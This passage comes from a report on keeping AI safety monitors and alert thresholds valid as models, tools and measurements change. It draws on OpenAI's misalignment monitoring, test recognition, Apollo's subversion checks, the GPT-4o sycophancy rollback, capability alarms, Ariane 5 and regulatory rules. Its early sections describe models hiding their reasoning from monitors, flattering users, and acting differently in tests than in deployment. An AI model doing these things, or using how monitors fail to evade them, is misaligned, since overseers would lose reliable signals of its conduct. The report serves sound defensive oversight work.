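Harmless sessions contain no harmful intent to state, so their scores may stay the same and resetting the threshold won't help, as with any weakened signal. The team would need a monitor that judges actions better, or records from outside the conversation, such as the network logs in OpenAI's Layer 3.

Sparser reasoning could also cause over-alerting. If the reviewer model is instructed to treat unexplained actions as suspicious, and the newer model explains less of what it does, harmless sessions will score higher too. Whether sparser reasoning leads to more alerts or fewer depends on the reviewer's instructions.

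OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company tracks flags for misaligned behaviour during a training run and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause it. The count can fall because the model is misbehaving less or because the model has become harder to interpret, so a lower count does not necessarily show progress.

OpenAI tries to avoid training its models to hide their reasoning from monitors. NDTV Profit reports that when a training example triggers a misalignment monitor, the company leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the example in training. This removes one incentive for the model to conceal misconduct, but its reasoning could still become sparser for other reasons.

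According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, a company that studies deception in AI models, will examine at OpenAI whether the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion would be detectable. The findings will apply to the models Apollo examines, so a later model would need its own check.

### Tests that a newer model recognises

A fixed test can go out of date when newer models detect that it is a test and earlier ones did not. OpenAI says that newer models are better at detecting inconsistent tool responses, artificial data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a certain behaviour.

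In one comparison, OpenAI found that models that often reason about what a test is looking for, which the company calls "metagaming", respected warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases. This is the reverse of the obvious worry that a model behaves better when it recognizes that it is being watched. The difference seems to be partly due to how the model interprets the test's purpose. If it concludes that a puzzle measures persistence, for example, it may treat a warning as one more obstacle.

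Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, but the rates measured in the test no longer matched those in deployment. A company could therefore still use such a test to choose the better of two models, but a rule such as "release only if the model ignores fewer than 2% of warnings" would no longer limit how often the model ignores warnings in deployment. Similarly, after a model update, a monitor's AUROC can stay high while a fixed threshold no longer gives the error rates it was set for.

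OpenAI's partial remedy is to take real conversations, remove identifying details, and have each model continue from the same point. For tasks that involve tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses from a snapshot of the original files and a record of the original session. Mistakes in the simulation can still reveal that it is artificial, and a better model will notice more of them, so the simulation has to improve along with the models.

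OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block a training run or its next stage. Such a threshold could go stale. The simplest way to check whether a model has recognised a test is to look for a remark saying so in its reasoning. If 20% of sessions contain such a remark under one model and 5% under the next, the newer model may be worse at recognising tests, or it may just mention them less often.

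### Quality monitors

Companies also watch for ordinary losses of quality, and two accounts from 2025 show how those alarms can fail. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that three infrastructure faults made its Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. The models had not been retrained. One fault sent some requests to servers configured for a different length of text, and the other two affected how the system chose each word.

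Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the loss of quality that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. The first fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. After a routine change to how the company distributed traffic, that share reached 16% in the worst hour.

A rough calculation shows why an average could miss this. Suppose a model normally solves 80% of test problems but only 40% of those affected by the fault. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average drops to 79.7%. Nobody would notice that drop on a test of 500 problems, where chance alone moves the result by about 1.8 percentage points. With 16% affected, the average would be 73.6%, which the test would probably reveal if someone ran it during that hour on the affected servers. The main problem was therefore that the quality tests covered too little of the live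 service to find a fault that affected only some of it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, but it did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it and had to withdraw it within days.

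None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. Its quality measures were also part of the problem, because people often like answers that agree with them. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Higher approval ratings were a fair sign of quality while models earned them by being helpful, but became less reliable once training had taught the model to earn them by agreeing with users.

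### Capability tests as alarms

Laboratories also test whether a new model is close to a dangerous level of skill in areas such as hacking or biology. A score on such a test can work as a company-wide alarm, since it may trigger stronger security or delay a release.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. It sets an alert threshold below each level, so that a model should cross the threshold before a later version becomes dangerous. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the threshold for one of the cybersecurity levels, although Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the level itself.

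The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level gives a company time to respond, but how much time depends on how fast models improve. Suppose the gap is one doubling of some measure of skill. If that measure doubles every seven months, a company that tests its models every six months will normally get a warning before they reach the critical level. If it doubles every four months, a model could be just below the alert threshold in one round of tests and well past the critical level by the next. The warning would then come too late, even though neither the threshold nor the test had changed. The company would have to lower the alert threshold or test more often.

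Anthropic uses some tests to rule out dangerous capabilities. If a model can't solve simplified versions of a dangerous task, it very probably can't do the real one, though solving them doesn't show that it can. *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that the model had saturated most of the automated tests of its ability to do AI research, so they no longer helped to rule out the level of autonomy that would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic had to rely more on other evidence, including a survey of its own staff.

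Suppose a model needs further investigation if it solves more than half of 20 test problems. When the best model solves six, the alarm stays off, which is useful information. Once every new model solves all 20, the alarm is stale because it always goes off, and staff can't use it to tell a slightly better model from a much better one. They may then start to treat it as a formality. Raising the limit to 19 would stop the alarm for weaker models, but those that solve all 20 would still set it off. The company therefore needs harder problems, and it has to decide what score on them corresponds to the old limit.

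### METR's time horizons

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. Hours are easy to understand, which makes them a tempting unit for setting limits.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows the risk of keeping a threshold after the measurement behind it changes. In March 2026, METR corrected how it calculated time horizons, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20% even though the models had not changed. Suppose a company had promised stronger security for any model with a horizon above 10 hours, and one of its models had a measured horizon of 12 hours. A 20% reduction would lower that to 9.6 hours, and the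 promise would no longer apply.

To keep the original meaning, the company would have to lower its limit to eight hours. But the correction was not the same for every model, so no single conversion suits them all. It would be safer to recalculate the horizons of the models the company had in mind when it chose the limit, and then set a new one. If the limit stays at its old value and horizons double every four months, a 20% cut in the measured horizons delays the date on which models reach the limit by about 39 days (log₂ 1.25 ≈ 0.32 doublings).

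METR has also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A limit of 24 hours would therefore be of little use, because METR could not reliably tell a horizon of 20 hours from one of 40. The company could set its limit below 16 hours, where the measurements are still informative, or treat any result of "at least 16 hours" as having crossed the limit. If it waited for a precise measurement above 24 hours, it would effectively have no alarm until METR had longer tasks.

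### Limits written in perplexity

OpenAI's November proposal would use another unit, perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

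A model's perplexity depends partly on how it divides text into tokens. Suppose two models give a passage the same total probability, whose natural logarithm is −400. If the first splits the passage into 200 tokens, its perplexity is exp(2), or 7.4. If the second splits it into 250, its perplexity is exp(1.6), or 5.0. A lower limit of 6 would stop the second model and allow the first, although they predict the passage equally well. A developer that changed how its models divide text would have to convert the limit, much as METR's users had to after the correction.

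OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom. The second weakness is more serious for an alarm, because a developer could make a model far better at long tasks by training it to reason for much longer, and the model would stay within the limit if its perplexity barely changed.

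OpenAI has published perplexity figures for its own models to encourage a common measure, but the figures come from internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. If OpenAI later corrected that code, other developers would need to know how much the correction changed the figures to tell whether an agreed limit still meant the same thing.

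## Change control for monitors inside an organisation

A team can recheck a threshold only if it knows that something has changed. The engineer who fine-tunes a model may never have met the engineer who set the monitor's threshold, and the release can go ahead without either considering the other's work. Change control is a set of rules about who may change a system, what they must check first and what they must record. Engineers in older industries have used it for decades, and one of the best-known accidents in those industries closely resembles the stale-threshold problem.

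### The Ariane 5 inquiry

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket's guidance unit was almost the same as the one on Ariane 4, particularly in its software. That software converted a value related to horizontal speed into a format that can't hold numbers above 32,767. The value could not get that high on Ariane 4's flight path, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, so the value overflowed and the unit shut down.

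The engineers had found seven variables that could overflow and protected four of them. To limit the computer's workload, they left the other three unprotected, believing that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. But the source code contained no reference to this reasoning, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification. The Board found that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review".

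A backup unit with the same hardware and software was running at the same time, and it had failed about 0.05 seconds earlier for the same reason. A second monitor with the same outdated baseline would give equally little protection.

The Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software, include flight-path data in specifications and tests, and give the documents that justify the code as much attention as the code itself. For a monitor, the configuration corresponds to the flight path, and the baseline justifies the threshold. Unlike the overflow, which destroyed the rocket within seconds, a stale threshold can go unnoticed for months.

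### Eight practices

The table applies these lessons to monitors. Most of the evidence shows that a problem exists without showing that the practice solves it. None of it comes from comparing companies that adopted a practice with those that didn't.

| Practice | Failure it prevents | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Store the configuration with the threshold | Nobody knows what the number was measured on | Ariane 5 inquiry |
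| Block or flag a deployment that doesn't match the record | A team replaces the model and forgets the monitor | Judgement; OpenAI's unmonitored workloads show a similar problem |
| Name an owner | A warning reaches nobody who has to act on it | Judgement |
| Set an expiry date | Unrecorded changes add up for years | Judgement, with mixed evidence from medicine |
| Revalidate after listed changes | A risky update goes live with the old threshold | Measurements of probes before and after updates |
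| Run old and new monitors side by side | The new monitor raises the usual number of alerts, but on different cases | Judgement |
| Replay past incidents | An update loses an attack that the monitor used to catch | Ariane 5 inquiry, for tests under realistic conditions |
| Log who changed a threshold and why | A temporary fix becomes permanent | Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's study of exclusions shows the problem |

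### A filled-in threshold record

For the hypothetical service with 1,000,000 conversations a day, a record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold and response | 2.326; sends the conversation to the review team |
| Target | Flag 1% of harmless conversations |
| Monitored model | Chat model 4.1, with a fingerprint of its weights |
| Scorer | Probe 7, reading layer 16 |
| Prompt format and tools | System prompt 12; web search and file reading |
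| Traffic | 6,400 harmless conversations sampled from 2 to 29 March |
| Result | 64 of 6,400 harmless examples and 75 of 100 harmful ones reached the threshold |
| Assumptions | Security firms send less than 2% of traffic; reviewers can read 12,000 alerts a day |
| Owner | J. Mori; deputy, P. Lane |
| Expires | 30 September |
| Recheck after | New weights, prompt format, tools or scorer; a new customer with over 1% of traffic; a missed attack |
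| Last change | 2 April: first threshold for model 4.1, set by J. Mori and approved by P. Lane |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anything in the file changes. It is more reliable than a version name because an engineer can replace a file and forget to update the name.

The traffic entry is the hardest to fill in well. Amazon Web Services' customer guidance, *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection*, recommends collecting production data over a representative period that includes busy hours, quiet hours and seasonal changes. A baseline drawn from four weeks in March, for example, would miss any summer change in traffic. The guidance covers how to set a baseline and detect departures from it, but not who should own it or when it should expire.

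The owner has to be a person rather than a shared mailbox, because someone must decide whether to hold a release. The deputy takes over if the owner is on holiday or leaves the company. When the record expires, the monitor must keep running, since a monitor with an outdated threshold usually catches more than no monitor. The system can warn the owner and block further releases until someone remeasures the error rates.

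### A model update meets the record

In June, the company fine-tunes the chat model on customer-service transcripts and calls the result 4.2. Before release, the deployment script compares the fingerprint of the new weights with the one in the record. They don't match, so the script holds the release and notifies Mori.

Mori runs the stored examples through the new model. Only 15 of the 6,400 harmless examples reach the threshold, far below 48, the lowest count that chance could explain. The detection rate for harmful examples has fallen from 75 in 100 to 57 in 100. The update has lowered every score by about 0.5. Mori resets the threshold to 1.826, which restores the detection rate to 75 in 100. On a second set of 6,400 harmless examples, 69 reach the new threshold, which is within the normal range.

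The team then replays 12 past incidents. The old configuration flagged ten, and the new one flags nine. At a detection rate of about 75%, one extra miss doesn't indicate a general decline, but the team now knows of a specific attack that the new configuration would miss. Mori finds that the attack scores just below the threshold and adds similar conversations to the examples for the next version of the probe.

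Next, the company runs the two thresholds side by side. It sends 5% of its traffic to model 4.2 for a day and records the alerts each threshold would raise. The old threshold would raise about 146 and the new one about 537, which matches the number from the same amount of traffic under model 4.1. If the team had replaced the scorer instead, it would also have to read some of the conversations that only one scorer flagged, because two scorers could each raise 10,000 alerts a day and agree on only 7,000 of them.

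Comparing a probe on two models takes more computing power, because both models have to process the same conversations. Using recorded or simulated scores instead takes less, but could miss a failure that the real system would reveal. Ariane 5's engineers replaced the guidance units with software models in their full flight simulations. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted that their technical reasons were valid but found that including the real system could have revealed the failure. After the accident, simulations with the unit's own software and the actual flight path reproduced the failure.

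Finally, Mori writes a new record for model 4.2, and Lane approves it. The log lists the old and new thresholds, both sets of counts and the reason for the change. The company also keeps the record for 4.1 in case it has to withdraw 4.2. If it went back to 4.1 but kept the threshold at 1.826, the monitor would flag 3.4% of harmless conversations, or about 33,900 a day. Storing the threshold with the model lets the company roll both back together.

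### Management of change in chemical plants

US chemical plants have followed similar rules, called "management of change", since the 1990s. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a rule from the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, requires written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before any such change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures it alters, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. The employer must also train affected staff before the equipment restarts. For a monitor, this would include telling reviewers about a new threshold before their queue changes.

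OSHA's management-of-change rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. A mechanic can swap a worn valve for another of the same specification without a review. In a letter of interpretation, OSHA (2006) said the rule does not require an employer to keep a file proving that a replacement was in kind.

This exemption is hard to apply to AI models. A company's specification for a new model probably covers the quality of its answers, its speed and its cost. A fine-tuned model could meet that specification and still shift a probe's scores, because the specification doesn't cover the internal states that the probe reads. An update is a replacement in kind for the monitor only if its error rates stay the same, which the team can't know without measuring them. Once the team has measured them, recording the results is little extra work.

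Some updates are riskier than others. Duan concludes that fine-tuning should trigger revalidation of activation probes by default. Quantization rarely damaged the probes' ranking, so it comes closest to a replacement in kind, but a quick count of alerts on stored harmless examples is still sensible.

Change control also covers thresholds. The trade magazine ISHN lists a new alarm set point, the value at which an alarm goes off, among the plant changes that need formal review. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes an industry standard that requires procedures for documenting, reviewing and approving changes to automatic safety systems, such as those that shut down a process, again except for like-for-like replacements.

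### Alarm set points

Control rooms in refineries and power stations have thousands of alarms, and the International Society of Automation (ISA) publishes a standard for managing them, ISA-18.2. For each alarm, engineers decide whether anyone needs it, where to set it, what happens if the operator ignores it and how the operator should respond. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) warns that an alarm system that works well can deteriorate as sensors and process conditions change, or if nobody enforces a policy on changes.

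ISA separates three kinds of oversight. Monitoring measures the alarms' performance, assessment compares the results with the organisation's goals, and an audit also examines whether its working practices are effective. An AI company could audit its change control by picking ten recent model updates and checking whether each has a threshold record. If three don't, the company has a problem even if its alert counts look normal.

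Settings that change from one operator to the next are a sign of uncontrolled changes. *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), a paper on the alarm management standard by the equipment maker Siemens, lists this as a common problem and attributes it to a lack of management-of-change procedures. The paper summarises a vendor's experience and gives no measurements, but the symptom is easy to look for in a log of threshold changes.

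The US rule for pipeline control rooms, eCFR's *§ 195.446 Control room management*, requires operators to verify the set points of safety-related alarms whenever someone calibrates or changes the instruments behind them, and at least once a calendar year, with no more than 15 months between checks. Every month, operators must also identify safety-related points with suppressed alarms, false alarms or manually fixed values that have lasted longer than the related work required. An AI company could keep a similar monthly list of raised thresholds, exclusions and disabled monitors.

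### Calendars and triggers

If the company reviews every threshold once a quarter and has no other checks, a change will go unreviewed for about six and a half weeks on average. After a downward shift like the one in June, the monitor would miss 181 more harmful conversations a day, or more than 8,000 by the next review.

A trigger avoids that wait, but only for recorded changes, so it can't respond to a supplier's silent update, for example. Suppose ten changes a year each damage a different threshold, and the company's triggers catch all but one, a silent update. With triggers alone, the threshold damaged by that update could stay stale indefinitely. With quarterly reviews alone, all ten thresholds would be stale for an average of six and a half weeks. With both, only the threshold that the triggers missed would stay stale, for at most about 13 weeks.

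The scheduled review has to include a new measurement. If the reviewer only compares the record with the settings, a silent update will go unnoticed again, because the company is still requesting the same version of the supplier's model. The company can also detect silent updates between reviews by sending the model the same few hundred texts every night and comparing the scores. If a classifier always gives the same text the same score, any difference is a reason to investigate. A language model's ratings may vary from run to run, so the team would first need to know how much they normally vary.

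*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the related question of how often to update models that estimate the risk of serious harm from AI. The experts did not agree on a frequency, but they generally agreed that new evidence should trigger updates and that a fixed schedule alone is not enough. Updating only on a schedule can be too slow when conditions change quickly and can waste effort when they don't. Possible triggers include the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack campaign and the failure of a core assumption.

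An attack campaign is worth adding to a monitor's list because it can lower the detection rate without changing any fingerprint. Jackson and colleagues also describe a system that tracks each assumption with its evidence and a confidence level, so maintainers can see which assumptions new information has undermined. In the example record, sales figures showing that security firms now send 4% of the traffic would invalidate an assumption and start a review. The workshop dealt with risk models rather than monitors, and its conclusions are expert opinion. Participants worried that the people who build risk models and evaluate AI have too few resources to keep up with new risks.

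### Evidence from clinical prediction models

Medicine has more data on scheduled and triggered updating because hospitals eventually learn what happened to their patients. Most of the medical studies examine either adjusting a model's predicted probabilities, which clinical researchers call recalibration, or refitting the whole model, so their findings apply to alert thresholds only by analogy.

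*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* notes that developers already update QRISK, a British score for heart disease risk, on a yearly schedule. EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of death after heart surgery, quickly became outdated because patients' outcomes were improving so fast. The paper also cites nine real examples in which changing how a model's inputs were measured made its predictions less accurate, which is a good reason to put such changes on a list of triggers.

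Updating helps when conditions have changed. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every updating strategy it tested worked better overall than leaving the model alone. Simple recalibration worked about equally well at different intervals, so the schedule may matter less than having one. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, researchers used a trigger to update models that predicted the survival of Covid-19 patients in New York. After every 500 new patients, they measured the models' error on the latest 2,000 and updated the models if it passed a set limit. The updated models always outperformed the originals.

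Updating can also do harm when nothing has changed. In one simulation in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, the event rate stayed constant, and the updated models' probabilities were further off than those of the model without updates. When the event rate rose or fell, the model without updates drifted further from its target at each step. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, found that updating from too little data can also do harm. They fixed a screening score on a 2015 survey of US students and applied it to four later surveys. AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated the average risk in three of the four. Refitting the whole model on 250 new records lowered its AUROC by about 0.04, while adjusting a single constant worked better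 in every repetition.

Ma and colleagues also cite a study of about 13.1 million later health-care visits, in which Simon and colleagues found no consistent advantage from rebuilding a suicide-risk model every year.

These results are a reason to schedule checks of a monitor's threshold rather than resets. A check does no harm if the threshold is still right. Every reset adds chance error, so a team that resets every quarter regardless of need could keep moving a threshold that was correct.

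Lists of triggers can also name the wrong changes. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicts deaths in seven Toronto hospitals, using records from 143,049 patients. Two hospitals upgraded their test for troponin, a sign of heart damage. The upgrade would be an obvious trigger to list, but it caused no detectable shift in the data. At another hospital, doctors began ordering two other blood tests in different numbers than before. This did shift the data, and AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. A list that covered only new equipment would have led to a needless alarm about the troponin test and missed the change in ordering.

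Subasri and colleagues updated their model when they detected a shift in the data, which improved its performance during the pandemic. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that detection depends heavily on sample size. A monitor that covers a small group of users may still need a scheduled check, because it may not have enough cases to detect a shift.

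### Review effort and delayed releases

A company that updates its models 40 times a year and checks all 25 of its monitors after each update does 1,000 checks a year. A program can do most of the work. But if each check uses a fresh sample of 6,400 harmless examples and passes when the monitor flags 48 to 80 of them, about 4% of checks will fail by chance even though the threshold is fine. That makes about 40 unnecessary investigations a year, or 20 working days if each takes half a day.

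The effect on releases is worse, because one failed check is enough to hold up an update. With 25 independent checks, about 64% of harmless updates would fail at least one, and engineers would soon learn to override the block. A better rule is to score a fresh second sample whenever the first count is out of range, and hold the release only if both fail. This would hold up only about 4% of harmless updates, and a doubled false-positive rate would still fail both checks almost every time.

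The company can also block only the riskiest changes, such as fine-tuning, a new scorer or a new prompt format, and flag the rest. It needs a faster route for urgent fixes too. If model 4.2 closed a serious security hole, the company might release it at once, set the threshold record to expire in three days and have reviewers read extra unflagged conversations in the meantime. These are engineering judgements that depend on how much harm a missed conversation could do.

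### Raising a threshold to quiet alerts

When a queue gets too long, the quickest fix is to raise the threshold. In the example, raising it by 0.25 would cut false alerts from about 10,000 a day to 5,000, but the monitor would also miss about 85 more harmful conversations a day without anyone noticing.

Sometimes this is still the right decision, since reviewers can't catch problems from alerts they don't read. The person who approves it should see the detection figures as well as the alert count, and should not be responsible for clearing the queue. The pipeline rule covers workload separately, requiring a check at least once a year that controllers have enough time to analyse and respond to alarms. An AI company that checked workload separately might decide to hire more reviewers instead.

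If an organisation raises an alert threshold, the change should have an end date, just as chemical plants have to consider one for their own changes. The log entry could read, "Raised by 0.25 until 15 July, while two reviewers are away. Expected effect: 85 more missed conversations a day." On 15 July, somebody has to lower the threshold or sign off on the extra misses again.

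## What regulators and standards require

US pipeline operators must verify the set points of safety-related alarms every year. Few rules on AI or statistical models are this specific. Most require organisations to monitor a system after release, and many call for a new check after a significant change, but they rarely mention the thresholds that trigger alerts.

The omission matters because the duty to recheck usually applies to the system that changed. A company that fine-tunes a chat model may have to retest the model but not the activation probe that monitors it, since the probe itself hasn't changed. The company could therefore comply fully without learning that the probe's false-positive rate had tripled.

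### Banking guidance in the United States

Bankers use "model risk" to mean the harm that can follow from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017. Under the FDIC (2024) version, banks should monitor the models they use, validate material changes, and review each model at least once a year.

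The yearly review covered whether the model worked as intended and whether "existing validation activities are sufficient". A careful bank could have read that as a reason to recheck a monitor's threshold, since testing against an outdated baseline is hardly sufficient, but the guidance did not explicitly require this.

Banks were also supposed to track overrides, cases where staff ignore or reverse a model's output, because a high rate often means the model needs revision. For a fraud monitor, this would help detect over-alerting, because reviewers would dismiss more alerts, but not under-alerting, which gives them fewer alerts to dismiss.

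On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still treats monitoring as sound practice and lists recalibration as one possible response when a model performs badly. But it drops the yearly review and the statement that material changes should undergo validation. The frequency and scope of changes are now among several factors that influence when and how a bank validates a model. The guidance contains nothing about rechecking a monitor's thresholds.

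It also has less force, because the agencies will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. They expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they exclude generative and agentic AI from its scope.

That exclusion could mean that two monitors of the same chatbot are treated differently. A bank's customer-service chatbot falls outside the guidance, and a language model that judges its conversations presumably does too. An activation probe on the chatbot might be covered, because it is an ordinary statistical classifier. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces a future request for information on banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that the request was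 still only planned in July.

### New York's rule on money-laundering monitors

The April revision also withdrew a 2021 federal statement on models that banks use to detect money laundering. These models closely resemble AI monitors because they compare customers' transactions with thresholds and send alerts to investigators.

Part 504 of New York State's financial regulations, which took effect in 2017, requires banks regulated by the state to document their detection scenarios and the assumptions and thresholds behind them. Banks must test the system before and after putting it into use, and keep analysing whether the thresholds are still relevant. Each bank's board or a senior officer must certify compliance every year.

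Of the rules and standards covered in this section, Part 504 most explicitly requires a monitor's thresholds to be rechecked. It was written for bank transactions, so it does not cover an AI laboratory's monitors. But it shows that a regulator can require these checks without choosing the thresholds itself.

### The UK regulator's expectations

The main UK text is the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023). It took effect on 17 May 2024 and covers UK banks, building societies and large investment firms permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements.

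Firms should monitor their models, and how often should depend on each model's importance and complexity. After a material change, they should compare the model's outputs from before and after the change with actual outcomes. The same applies to changes that build up over time in models that adjust themselves. A fraud detector that recalibrates every night might never change much in one step, but the firm should still test the accumulated change.

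The principles are less direct about thresholds. Firms should judge a model's performance against thresholds based on the criteria they used during development, and those criteria can become outdated. However, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects validators to consider whether the monitoring is adequate, and periodic revalidation to establish whether earlier findings still hold. A validator would therefore have good grounds to challenge an old alert threshold.

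A paragraph on linked models is more relevant. If a firm adjusts a model whose output feeds into another model, it should assess the effect on the second model and tell that model's owner. A monitored model feeds its monitor in much the same way. But the paragraph covers only adjustments that compensate for a model's known limitations. To apply it to a monitor, a firm would also first have to record that the monitor depends on the monitored model.

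### Predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software that counts as a device. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before significantly changing an authorised device, but a *predetermined change control plan* can remove that need. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the manufacturer describes its future changes in the original application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make them without a new submission each time.

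The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled* (2025) device software. The guidance isn't binding, but the plans have a basis in statute, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A plan has three parts:

1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. A modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them.
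3. An assessment of their impact, including benefits and risks.

Suppose a manufacturer plans to retrain a model every year on data from new hospitals. Its protocol could allow release only if the new version catches at least 80% of cases at the recommended threshold and raises false alarms for no more than 5% of other patients. A version with a stale threshold would fail that test, but it could pass if the protocol required only an AUROC of at least 0.85.

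A plan guarantees a fresh check after each planned change, but the value of that check depends on what the manufacturer proposed and the FDA accepted. Monitoring after release also depends largely on the device and its plan. US device rules require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but these reports come much later than a change in the alert rate.

Medical device manufacturers must already recheck some instruments. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for their industry. Clause 7.6 of the standard covers the calibration of measuring equipment and requires manufacturers to revalidate measuring software, as appropriate, after changes. The clause applies to instruments that show whether a product meets its requirements, such as a factory test rig, so it does not cover an alert threshold in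 a hospital.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act became law in 2024, but a 2026 amendment postponed its duties for high-risk systems. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written monitoring plan, collecting and analysing performance data throughout each system's lifetime. This is the firmest general duty to monitor in any of these regimes. The monitoring must show whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those for accuracy and robustness.

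Under the EU AI Act, a change requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements, only if it is a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Providers can therefore plan for routine updates, much as manufacturers do with the FDA.

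The EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to recheck a monitor's alert threshold. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but only before release. Article 72 doesn't require a threshold check in the provider's post-market monitoring plan, though a provider could include one and a regulator might well welcome it.

### Rules for frontier models

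The Act has separate duties for general-purpose AI models, and companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, covers the most advanced models. Signatories monitor these models after release and give the EU's AI Office a report on each one, explaining why the model's risks are acceptable.

A company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined this explanation. The chapter's examples include further training, access to new tools and a material change in how people use the model. If the change is deliberate, the company should finish the update before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it also updates the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

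This list of triggers is good and overlaps with the changes that can make a threshold stale. The chapter also gives the monitoring of inputs and outputs as an example of a safeguard, and requires a company to reassess its safety framework if safeguards have become materially less effective. The need for reasonable grounds is the weak point, because operators of a monitor that alerts too rarely have few reasons to suspect a problem. A company that hasn't measured the detection rate may therefore have no grounds to act.

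A company could close this gap itself. Its report has to include the foreseeable conditions under which its explanation would no longer hold, and the company could make a detection rate below, say, 70% one of them. It would then need to keep measuring that rate.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain how the developer reviews whether its safeguards are adequate when it decides to deploy a model. Developers must also publish a new report when they release a substantially modified version, but their own frameworks explain how they decide what counts as substantial. The law has no specific requirement for a monitor's thresholds.

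The original version of Colorado's 2024 AI Act had a more precise trigger. It required organisations that use high-risk systems to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. A stale threshold could still have remained in use for three months after such a change. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 and continued to debate its contents, so the original text is more useful as an example of drafting than as evidence of a current duty.

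### Voluntary standards and NIST's report

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a voluntary standard for how organisations manage AI. It requires an organisation to decide what to monitor, how and when, and to repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. These requirements do not mention alert thresholds, but an auditor could reasonably ask whether thresholds are covered.

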